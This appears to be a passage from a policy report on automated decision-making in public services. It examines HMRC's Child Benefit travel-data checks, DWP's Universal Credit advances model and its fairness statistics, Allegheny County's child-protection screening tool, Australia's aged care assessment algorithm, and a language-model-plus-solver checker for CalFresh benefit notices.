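Dropping the upfront payroll check does not explain the whole difference between the pilot and the rollout. The percentages in the table include the people the check cleared, and the ineligible share still fell from 54% to 38%. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision in the autumn to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof. Some of the 14,400 may therefore not have been entitled, and some of the 9,300 may have been eligible but not answered. The five-year search may also have added false matches.

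The payroll check also would not have protected most of the eligible families. If the pilot's version had removed the same share of matches in the rollout, it would have prevented suspensions for about 3,000 families. The simpler version, which gave claimants the benefit of the doubt, would have prevented them for 5,327. At least 8,800 eligible families would still have temporarily lost their payments, because HMRC stopped paying before hearing from them.

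### The auditors' verdict and the restart

The National Audit Office called the use of travel data innovative, accepted that the pilot had shown it could find ineligible claims, and said this experience should not deter HMRC from trying new methods. It also credited HMRC with changing the process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble and with quickly ordering an internal audit. HMRC put the savings from the first rollout at £60 million.

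The auditors mainly criticised how HMRC had managed the expansion. Nobody had overall responsibility for the programme, and working-level staff had removed an important safeguard without anyone senior questioning it. HMRC tracked how many claims it found ineligible and how much money it saved, but had no direct measure of what happened to eligible families. Complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, but HMRC noticed the problem in mid-October because calls were increasing. It had handled over 22,500 calls by February. It could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average for their money. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of about £63 each.

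HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, which spared more than 14,000 people whom the Home Office had already matched. It resumed them in March 2026, with 50 new cases a week. Staff now check payroll records first, and the travel data include ferries and trains. HMRC leaves out people in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and children born after the supposed absence. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four, and keeps paying the benefit for at least a month while it waits for an answer.

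By late July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new process and closed about 650, almost half of which had found the family ineligible. That share is higher than 39%, but early figures can be unrepresentative. In the first rollout, only 8% of the cases closed by December were ineligible, because HMRC cleared eligible families first. Marks expects the programme to save less than the £350 million once forecast, and HMRC is considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference. A longer period would again increase the chance that missing journey records make a family wrongly appear absent, so accuracy would depend heavily on the new checks.

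### Whom the advances model refers

DWP's learned model refers the riskiest requests for Universal Credit advances to an official. DWP's fairness assessment, published in July 2025, compares across groups how likely the model was to refer a request and how likely officials were to refuse a referred request. On each measure, a value of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Refused after referral |
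|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP regards it as a good sign when the groups referred more often are also refused more often. People aged 16 to 24 were referred more often, and officials refused more of those requests, so the model may have been reflecting a real difference in risk. This explanation fails for people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them nearly three times as often as the comparison group, but officials were much less likely to find a reason to refuse. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for some age groups and promised to retrain it.

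The result for nationality is harder to judge. Officials refused referred requests from UK and non-UK nationals at nearly the same rate, so a referral was about equally reliable for both groups. But non-UK nationals were still much more likely to go through a check that ended in approval. If officials refuse a share *p* of the referred requests from UK nationals, then the relative chance of being referred and then approved is

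2.27 × (1 − 0.97*p*) / (1 − *p*),

which is at least 2.27 whatever the value of *p*. Amsterdam's figures showed the same conflict between judging a model by how often its flags are right and judging it by how many people it troubles needlessly.

DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral, so a mistaken refusal makes the model look more accurate, as with the Dutch childcare corrections. DWP could not test for differences by ethnicity because too few of the people referred had answered its optional equality questions.

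In August 2026 the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, closed its inquiry into the model. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concludes, partly from classified information, that EU citizens face no increased risk of disadvantage. This is a stronger claim than the assurance that nationality is not a risk factor, and excluding nationality from the model's inputs does not guarantee it. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with a referral rate for non-UK nationals more than twice that for UK nationals, although DWP did not publish a separate figure for EU citizens.

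### What DWP knows about the model's accuracy

DWP reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample, which it built by combining requests the model had rated low-risk and high-risk "in equal proportions". This cannot mean equal numbers from each group, because the model could then be at most twice as effective as the sample. If officials refuse a share *H* of high-risk requests and a share *L* of low-risk ones, they would refuse (*H* + *L*)/2 of such a sample, and *H* cannot be more than twice that. DWP presumably drew the same fraction of each group, or adjusted for the difference afterwards. The sample would then resemble requests in general, and its refusal rate would be close to the base rate.

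Even so, the model's precision cannot be calculated from this ratio alone, because it also depends on how common fraud is. If 1% of all requests are fraudulent, a model that is 2.9 times better than chance has a precision of 2.9%, and about 97 of every 100 people it refers are honest. If 10% are fraudulent, 71 of every 100 people it refers are honest. The Department for Work and Pensions withholds the number of requests the model handles, its design and the details of its training data from the public record of the tool, under an exemption in freedom of information law.

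The model's savings are small. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter from the department's top official to MPs, puts them at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials had refused. DWP says the model has helped to more than halve the estimated scale of advances fraud. The model may deter some fraud not counted in these savings, but most of the fall must have come from other controls. DWP also has no formal programme for measuring how many advance requests are fraudulent. For 2024–25 it could say only that advances fraud and error cost between nothing and £60 million.

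The model is faster than the in-person appointments it replaced. DWP used to require every Universal Credit claimant to attend one before it paid an advance. Most people now get the money on the day they ask for it.

### A test model for Targeted Case Reviews

DWP's larger checking programme covers existing Universal Credit claims. A Targeted Case Review checks whether a claimant is receiving the right amount, and may find that DWP has paid too much or too little. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) say millions of people will go through one in the coming years. Their paper, *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, is the first empirical study of the scheme and draws on interviews with 22 claimants.

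In 2024–25 only 20% of the reviews found an incorrect claim, fewer than DWP had expected, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). The programme still saved an estimated £581 million over three years, far more than the advances model did. Besides the advances model, DWP had four learned models in development or testing at the time.

In November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a learned model on live Universal Credit claims to help choose which ones to review. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported that the department said staff would make all the decisions, and that researchers warned some claimants could be put at a disadvantage.

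Such a model could spare claimants unnecessary reviews. At a precision of 20%, a million reviews find 200,000 incorrect claims and include 800,000 people whose claims are correct. If a model raised precision to a hypothetical 30%, DWP could find the same number of incorrect claims with about 667,000 reviews, and about 333,000 fewer people with correct claims would be reviewed. But if DWP still carried out a million reviews, 700,000 people with correct claims would be reviewed. How much claimants gained would depend mostly on how many reviews DWP chose to carry out.

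### The answer of October 2026

In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked DWP how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023. He also asked how many of the referrals had been upheld and how the rates differed between groups. Lilian Greenwood, replying for the government, gave none of the figures and said that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (*Social Security Benefits*, Spencer and Greenwood, 2026).

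The reply is probably true as worded. The advances model assesses requests for advances, not whole claims. It sends each request to an official who approves or refuses payment, and any fraud investigation would come later. A model that picked claims for Targeted Case Reviews would also fit the wording, because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and is not in itself a fraud investigation.

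But a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that no model affects who comes under suspicion. DWP describes the advances model's output as the probability that an advance is fraudulent. DWP also had figures close to those Spencer wanted. Ten months earlier, Schofield had given MPs the number of refusals, and the fairness assessment contains relative referral and refusal rates by age. Greenwood could have given these figures and explained how a referral differs from an investigation.

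### Before an official decides

The assurance that a person decides is meaningful for the advances model, because hiding the score from officials and mixing in low-risk requests should make it harder for them to defer to the model. Researchers have studied the risk of such deference in child protection.

None of this applies to the wait before the decision. Among requests that the model referred and an official then approved, the median delay was only one day, but half of these applicants may have waited longer, and the figure leaves out honest people whom an official wrongly refused. Delay matters here because an advance is meant for people who cannot cover their bills until their first regular payment.

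A review of an existing claim can be a much heavier burden. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports on a 64-year-old woman whose claim DWP reviewed repeatedly over two years, although her doctor had warned the department that she was a suicide risk. DWP is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but it broke that rule, apologised, and then broke it again. A complaints body twice upheld her complaints, and in November 2026 DWP told her that she would face no more reviews. There is no sign that a model selected her, but her case shows that a minimum gap like the one in France protects people only if the agency enforces it.

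The departments differ most in what happens to the money while an official looks into a case.

| System | How it picks people | Payment before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit, 2025 | Fixed rule for matching travel records | HMRC suspended it at once |
| Child Benefit, since March 2026 | The same kind of rule, after a payroll check | HMRC keeps paying for at least a month and suspends if there is no reply |
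| Universal Credit advances | Learned model with a cut-off | DWP holds back the advance, typically for a day if it then approves |

Claimants also have little chance to challenge their selection by the model. DWP allows appeals against payment decisions but has no separate process for the model's selections. Someone who gets the advance a week late therefore cannot appeal, because DWP did not refuse the payment. The official handling the request cannot explain the delay, because DWP hides the model's role from staff to avoid influencing their judgement.

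## Overriding a score: child protection in Allegheny County and aged care in Australia

British officials who handle Universal Credit advances never see the model's score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers see a score when someone reports a child, and they need a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate if the score is very high. In Australia, an algorithm has determined how much funded home care an older person can get since November 2025, and the assessor who interviewed the person cannot change the result, even if it looks clinically wrong. The Allegheny tool is a learned model that helps staff choose which families to investigate, while the Australian one combines hand-coded rules with regression equations and sets the level of support itself.

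### What the Allegheny score predicts

When someone calls the county's hotline, a worker mainly has to decide whether to send an investigator. State law lets the county choose whether to investigate or dismiss what Pennsylvania calls general protective service referrals, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in a brief on the tool. The worker has the caller's account and can look up records on the people named in it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes records with hundreds of data items, including criminal history and earlier contact with child welfare. Few people could weigh all of that systematically for every call.

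The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county has used since August 2016, reduces these records to a score from 1 to 20. The current version predicts the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report. Most of the research was done on the first version, which also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county deliberately left what the caller said out of the model because it wanted the score to help when the call is vague or incomplete.

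Officials propose removing a child and a judge decides, so the model learns partly from the child protection system's own past conduct. The county included this objection in its list of frequently asked questions. Its best answer comes from data outside the system. Vaithianathan and colleagues reported in JAMA Pediatrics in 2020 that children with the highest scores had received hospital treatment for injuries about three times as often as children with scores in the lower half. Emergency doctors do not act on the score, so it must contain some information about real danger. It is harder to say how much of the score reflects danger and how much reflects a family's long contact with public agencies. Virginia Eubanks pointed out in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that when parents pay privately for therapy or drug treatment, county data does not record it.

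### The rule for the highest scores

By default, the county investigates reports that score near the top of the scale. A worker who wants to dismiss one needs a supervisor to override the score. A later version of the tool added a milder rule for low scores, recommending that workers dismiss some reports that involve no young children. Workers decide what to do with reports that score in between.

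The rule for high scores makes it harder to dismiss a report than to pursue it. An agency might want this because the failure it fears most is a child dying after a dismissed report, while a needless investigation rarely makes the news. But investigations can be intrusive and traumatic, as *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, notes in its discussion of racial disparities.

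Whether an override helps depends on which cases people use it for. In an invented example, the tool marks 1,000 reports for mandatory investigation, and 400 of them concern a child in danger. Supervisors release 240 reports from investigation. If they choose no better than chance, 96 of the released reports concern a child in danger, and the share of dangerous cases among the remaining 760 is still 40%. If they are half as likely to release a dangerous case as a harmless one, 60 of the released reports concern a child in danger, and the share among the remaining reports rises to about 45%. Even fairly good supervisors would therefore leave some endangered children without an investigation, and the county has to weigh that harm against sparing 180 other families an investigation they didn't need.

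### Decisions made on faulty scores

A software fault provided an unplanned test of the rule. The county confirmed to the Associated Press in 2022 that, for more than two years, the tool had sometimes displayed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores the tool should have shown and then examine what staff had done with real reports about children.

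Staff in Allegheny County changed their decisions when the county introduced the tool, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. An override rule works only if staff reject wrong scores more often than correct ones, and this finding is good evidence against letting the score decide alone.

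However, the result covers only one kind of mistake, in which the displayed score differed from the score the same model would have given with correct inputs. Workers could still read the underlying records and hear the caller, so they had a fair chance of noticing that a family's score did not fit its history. A model can also be wrong because its training data reflect years of unequal investigation. The records and the score would then be consistent, and workers would have much less reason to object.

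Dutch officials reviewing childcare benefit claims saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. They therefore could not defer to a particular score, or notice when one was absurd. The Allegheny result suggests that being able to notice absurd scores has some value.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Ho and Burke of the Associated Press reported in *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (2022) that from August 2016 to May 2018, the tool flagged 32.5% of Black children reported as neglected for mandatory investigation, compared with 20.8% of white children. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of screening decisions and interviewed the workers who made them. They found that if the county had followed the score alone, the share of reported children investigated would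 have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points higher when workers made the decisions.

The workers told the researchers that they looked at the family's whole situation and allowed for what they believed were the tool's errors. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of how agencies use such tools, describes the result as workers reducing bias by overriding erroneous decisions. "Erroneous" slightly overstates the finding, because a smaller racial gap does not prove that each override was correct, and Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were more mixed than those on race.

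Accuracy is hard to measure in every study of the tool because the worker and the model both influence the outcome used to judge them, which is whether the child is removed. A judge will seldom remove a child whom nobody has investigated. If a worker dismisses a high-scoring report, removal therefore becomes less likely, and the dismissal looks right on the tool's own measure. Investigating the report makes removal more likely, which makes the high score look right.

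County officials replied to Cheng and colleagues that workers can always override the tool and that the comparison was hypothetical. Allegheny never let the score decide every case, but the threshold rule moves practice towards the score for the highest-scoring families, so the effect of following the score alone matters. After the county sent them an updated dataset in April 2022, the researchers repeated the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), and the main finding held.

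In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Gerchick and colleagues, several of them at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), criticise the thresholds as policy decisions that the county made within a technical design. For example, a household gets the highest score of any child in it, which tends to push large families over the threshold. Some inputs record whether a person has ever been in jail or used behavioural health services, so these events affect a family's score however long ago they happened. A supervisor can override the score for one family, but the tool will still flag the next family with the same kind of record.

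A 2019 evaluation that the county commissioned from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince supports its defence. It found that the tool had helped staff to identify more children who needed further help and had narrowed the racial gap in the opening of cases. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues, who compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, whereas the evaluation compared them with workers before the tool was introduced. In both comparisons, the racial gap was smaller when workers used the tool. However, the evaluation found no evidence that the tool had made decisions more consistent between workers, which is often the main benefit agencies hope for from a score.

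Allegheny County has kept the tool. On its 2026 web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county describes the model as a support for call screeners and supervisors, and says it has helped other jurisdictions decide whether such a tool would suit them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* reports that an ACLU survey found in 2021 that 26 states had considered predictive analytics in child welfare.

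### Experiments on human review

The Allegheny studies examine past decisions by staff. *Better Together* tests the effect of a score more directly by comparing decisions on real reports where workers had access to a risk tool with decisions on reports where they did not. Among children with low scores, workers without the tool investigated Black children more often than others, and this gap was smaller when workers had the tool. Without the tool, there were no comparable gaps by gender, ethnicity or socioeconomic status.

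According to the study, one possible explanation is that the score changed whom workers compared a child with. A worker who had unconsciously compared a Black child with a stereotype of Black families now compared the child with other low-risk children. The workers also said that they wanted to treat families more equally, so the same tool might have less effect in an office where nobody shares that aim. The study includes this caveat and calls for tests elsewhere. It is the strongest recent evidence that a score and a person can correct each other, but the tool only advised staff, so the study provides little evidence about tools that bind them.

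*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants read about fictional teachers and decided whose contract to renew, with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the second experiment, they were more likely to accept advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Only the third experiment used civil servants, who were Dutch, and they did not show this pattern.

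Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were on their guard because the childcare benefits scandal had just been in the news. That is plausible, but it would mean the effect could fade. The vignettes also differ from agency work in ways that probably matter more, since participants had no queue of files, no supervisor to persuade, and no risk of ending their careers over one bad dismissal. Even if people follow an algorithm no more than they follow an expert, they may follow both too readily.

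Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed child protection workers in Allegheny County, and found that how much they relied on the score depended partly on organisational pressures and incentives, and on what they knew about a family that was missing from the model's data.

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, doubts that agencies should rely on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for it. He argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies assign them, and that the policies do harm because promising oversight makes it acceptable to adopt flawed tools. Blame also tends to fall on the front-line worker rather than the agency that bought the system. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show by experiment that the planned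 form of review works.

Allegheny's workers did better than this argument would predict. But nobody knew that they would when the county adopted the tool in 2016, and the evidence that they could spot faulty scores is available only because a fault occurred. Green's demand for evidence before a tool is adopted therefore still applies.

### How Australia built its aged care algorithm

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool classifies older people who want help at home for funding, rather than selecting people for checking. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, and the tool assigns one of eight funding classifications, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. A separate algorithm sets how urgent the case is. The programme, Support at Home, began on 1 November 2025 together with a new Aged Care Act.

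In *Aged care single assessment system*, the national audit office (ANAO) calls the algorithm "rules-based", but the government often stresses that it is built on data from over 22,000 assessments, which sounds more like a learned model. Internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law show that both descriptions are partly right. The algorithm has three layers.

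1. It classifies what the person can do, such as washing, dressing or managing money.
2. It takes account of how well the person's needs are already being met, for instance by a relative.
3. It adjusts for "compounding factors" that make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and support. This layer consists of regression equations.

The Aged Care Rules, which have the force of law, spell out the first two layers but not the regression equations in the third. A regression gets its weights from data, so the third layer is in effect a small learned model inside a hand-coded system. Its weights stay fixed until the department revises them.

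Some of the hand-coded part is easy to follow, such as the eligibility test for home support (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). A person qualifies with a total below 20 on ten questions about activities such as eating, walking and climbing stairs, or below 14 on seven questions about activities such as shopping and using the telephone. Any score above zero in the sections on cognition, mental health or frailty is also enough. Since 20 and 14 appear to be the maximum scores, almost any loss of independence qualifies someone. The dispute is about how much support they then get.

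The department began with prototypes in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a trial in which assessors tried the tool on actors playing older people. A three-month national trial from April 2023 produced 22,002 assessments. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* reports that experts used the answers to estimate how much support someone would need. If so, the algorithm was built to imitate expert judgement, and nobody has shown how well its results predict what older people later need.

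Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the trial data for the department. It mainly considered whether the data were fit for a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments without directly determining funding. It said it would be prudent to operate such a system without financial consequences for a period. Its remit did not cover whether the algorithm would be good enough to remove the human decision-maker, and it asked the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

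The data were also sparse for some measures. Assessors used the incontinence and depression scales in under 3% of cases, or fewer than about 660 people each, mainly because few people met the criteria for them. They seldom used the cognitive tests, including one designed for Indigenous Australians, in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. Fixed weights are most likely to be inaccurate for rare conditions, where an experienced assessor would be most useful.

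### What an assessor may still decide

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override. The trials had also included one. According to *What are human assessors good for*, The Medical Republic's report on a Senate inquiry hearing, officials said the government had decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget.

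Assessors can still use the override button to recommend some short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a move to residential care. But under the manual issued for November 2025, they should not use it to change someone's ongoing level of home support, for instance from level 3 to level 4. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing based this instruction on legal advice that the Rules prescribe the criteria for each level and do not allow a different one. The software prompts anyone who overrides a result to give a reason, and the department planned to monitor these cases and raise them with the assessment organisations as part of managing their contracts.

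An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision after the algorithm has run. At the hearing Senator David Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was. Julia Atkinson of the department answered that delegates check whether the assessor has filled in the tool properly, and described the decision as running the algorithm on an accurate picture of the older person. This check can catch a wrongly ticked box, which under fixed rules may be worth a lot of money to the older person, but it can't catch a wrong result when every box is right.

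Assessors also write free-text notes, which do not enter the calculation but help with the support plan, which sets out how the person might use the money. So the information most likely to reveal a poor fit, such as an illness that varies from day to day, may affect the plan but not the budget. About 24% of assessments take place by telephone, and in these the assessor will miss some things that would be obvious in the person's home.

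### The government's case for consistency

The old system gave assessors wide discretion. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the inquiry that people with similar clinical needs had received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of approved home care packages were at the highest level, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Around A$4 billion in allocated funds was unspent, which Pugh linked partly to people getting more than they needed.

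Differences in need alone do not easily explain the regional figures. Because money for aged care is limited, a generous assessor in one town can lengthen the wait in another. The unspent A$4 billion is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when no local provider has staff.

A little arithmetic helps to show what consistency buys. Suppose needs run from level 1 to level 8, and measure a method by its average squared error, which breaks down as

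average squared error = (average error)² + (spread of the errors)².

In an invented example, assessors are right on average, but their decisions vary around the right level with a standard deviation of one level. Their average squared error is 0² + 1² = 1. An algorithm gives identical answers the same result, so it avoids this inconsistency. But people who give identical answers can still differ in need because of something the form does not ask about. If that difference also has a standard deviation of one level, the algorithm's average squared error is also 1. If its results are also one level too low on average, its error is 1² + 1² = 2, which is worse than the assessors'.

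An override can reduce the errors caused by what the form leaves out, but it also brings back some of the variation between assessors. The department could collect evidence on which effect is larger, because the software already records overrides and their reasons. It could then compare override rates between regions and assessors and question the outliers, without forbidding overrides for everyone.

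### Evidence of wrong results

An older person can ask the department to review a classification within 28 days. Liao counts 989 requests in the roughly seven months since November 2025, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The monthly rate therefore rose about tenfold, though publicity may account for part of the increase. By early June 2026 the department had finished with 606 of the 989 requests.

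| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Not itemised | 65 |

The department changed the decision in 22% of finished review requests, or 59% of those in which it either affirmed or changed the decision. The share reported at the earlier Senate hearing was lower, at 24 of 181 finished reviews (13%). None of these figures is an error rate for the algorithm, because people who ask for a review are not typical. Many others who got too little will not have asked, and hardly anyone who got too much would complain.

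It is also unclear what a successful review corrects. The Rules presumably bind the reviewer as well as the assessor, so a review can fix a wrong input or a procedural fault but not the weights. A person whose answers were all recorded accurately would then gain nothing from a review, however poor their result. Some of the affirmed decisions may involve such people.

According to Liao, the tool repeatedly failed to recognise the urgency of motor neurone disease, in which a person can lose the ability to move, speak and swallow within months. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for these cases. The fault was traceable and fairly quickly repaired, as people hope faults in written rules will be. But the new pathway covers only this disease, so it doesn't help an assessor whose client has another fast-moving illness.

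Open Forum also criticises the tool's construction, arguing that it draws on 11 validated instruments, each with its own error rate, and that the errors compound. If each instrument were right 95% of the time and, in the worst case, any single mistake changed the result, the final classification would be right only 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). In practice, assessors use only the instruments that a case calls for, and many small errors will not change anyone's level. More worryingly, the article suggests that the algorithm may systematically award less than experts would. That shortfall would be the average error in the formula above, and a consistent algorithm would apply it to everyone.

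Nobody has published a test of this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the tool after complaints and reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. But the investigation did not examine whether the clinical results were correct or how often they were wrong (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). In response, the department cited its 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 later ones that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials had also admitted they consulted nobody on the final algorithm.

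### A black box that people could read

In October 2025 a department official wrote in an internal email that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman said it was a "technological black box" unless the department became more open. The official was right that the algorithm could be scrutinised, since anyone can work through a regression equation once they have it, but the Ombudsman was right that it was opaque to older people, who did not have the equation. The same was true of the Dutch childcare scorecards.

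The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet say whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result. Reproducibility would be a useful standard, because a family could then check whether a disappointing classification came from a wrong answer on the form or from the algorithm's weights.

Liao reports that Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, has likened the tool to Robodebt. In both, staff had to accept a formula's output. But there is an important legal difference between them. Robodebt's averaging contradicted the law on how to calculate income, so a court could declare the debts invalid. The law itself adopts most of the aged care formula, so a person who gets too little care may have no legal error to challenge, and whoever writes the rules has to provide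 the remedy.

### Discretion returns by other routes

Pressure to change the rules grew through 2026. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result on clinical grounds. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the bill had passed the Senate by early July, although the governing Labor party voted against it. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, had defended the tool until then, but now promised that the government would develop its own form of oversight.

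The government added an escalation pathway for complex cases where the result does not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can change what goes into the system, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The department also allowed edits to completed assessments. The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that critics responded that the real problem is how the tool turns correct information into a classification.

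Editing inputs helps when someone has forgotten to record a fall or a diagnosis. But an assessor who is sure that a client needs level 5, and who cannot openly override the score, may be tempted to change the answers, for example by recording more difficulty with dressing than before. There is no evidence that assessors do this. If they did, they would bring back the inconsistency that the department wanted to remove, and they would leave no written reasons, as they would with an open override. The altered answers would also enter the data that the department uses to revise the algorithm.

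The Australian government has set aside A$18.1 million to review and refine the aged care assessment algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*. An independent review should report in the first half of 2027. A route for exceptional circumstances is due to open in January 2027, but Kate Chaney, the independent MP behind a 2026 bill on automated decisions, complains that it covers only "clearly incorrect" results (The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*). The Ombudsman had recommended a broader power for delegates to substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, but the department merely noted that recommendation.

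In November a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to allow overrides. The committee found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays in care, according to Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*. Delays also have other causes, and an override would not help people who are still waiting for an assessment. About 113,150 people were already waiting for one in October 2025, before the algorithm began making the final decision, and ANAO puts their average wait at 53.5 days.

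### Disability support is next

The government is introducing automated tools into the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for disabled Australians. Chaney told parliament that the tools would determine first who is eligible and then how much support each person gets. Chaney accepts that automation can handle routine decisions faster and more consistently, and free staff to work on complicated ones.

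Disability needs may be harder to assess with a standard formula than the needs of old age. Two people with the same diagnosis can need very different things depending on their work, their home and who lives with them, and a budget may affect decades of a person's life. Ross Joyce, head of the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, told The Medical Republic that the federation's members worry about how standardised assessments will affect access and support, and that people need a meaningful right to human review. In aged care, people have had a right to ask for review from the start, but the reviewer has had little power to depart from the formula.

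## Benefit and tax law written as code to check a language model

Most of Australia's aged care formula is part of the law. Many other benefit and tax rules are precise enough to write as a program, and researchers have begun to pair such programs with large language models, the learned models behind chatbots. In some designs, the language model reads payslips and forms, and the program calculates the benefit or tax due. In others, an official or a language model drafts a decision with reasons, and the program checks whether the law allows it. This rule layer contains the law itself, so it can detect a language model's legal errors.

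As early as 1986, researchers turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program using Prolog, a programming language for stating rules and facts (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026, *Confidently Wrong*). Coding law by hand is slow and expensive. Direct File, the IRS's own filing system, took more than two years and $16 million to build (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026, *Law And Order*). Researchers therefore now ask language models to write the code as well, which creates a second place where a model can go wrong.

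### How California's regulations become logic

CalFresh is California's version of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income Americans buy food. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) presents a checker for CalFresh notices, the letters in which a county explains why it has approved, cut or stopped someone's benefit. The tested notices came from counties rather than a language model, but the checker itself used a language model, OpenAI's o1, to translate English into logic.

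They first converted the state's regulations in three steps.

1. They split the regulations into separate provisions.
2. Software picked out the operative nouns and verbs, such as "gross income" and "exceeds", and merged terms with nearly the same meaning. This produced a fixed vocabulary in which each term had a legal citation.
3. o1 rewrote each provision as a logical rule, using only that vocabulary. The rule kept a link to its source.

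The income rule came out as

if GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize), then not Applicant_Eligible.

The county's explanation then went through the same translation. The researchers added the facts of the case, such as income and household size, and passed everything to a solver called Z3, which tests whether a set of statements can all be true together. If they cannot, Z3 returns a small group of conflicting statements, and the citations show which provisions are involved.

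In one case from 2020, San Diego County stopped the benefits of a man living alone because his income exceeded the limit for one person. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found no contradiction in the original decision. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the explanation the same, the solver reported a conflict and identified the income provision.

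### What the tests covered

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla used 50 published decisions from appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They did not have the original case files, so they reconstructed the notices and facts from the decisions. Each case appeared twice, once with its real outcome and once with the outcome reversed. The solver gave the expected answer about 98% of the time, and all its mistakes were in student cases.

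The reversed cases were easy, however, because a statement like "Your income is too high, so you are eligible" obviously contradicts itself. A real faulty notice is more likely to contain an outdated limit, a forgotten exception or a misread wage, and the researchers did not insert errors like these.

The checker was also less exact about which provision a reversed decision had broken. In income cases it scored 0.51 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if the right provision is missing or if wrong ones accompany it. The paper reports that the right provision was consistently on the list. If it was always there, and *p* is the share of listed provisions that were right, then

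F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*) = 0.51,

which makes *p* about one-third. A lawyer would have had to discard roughly two provisions for each useful one.

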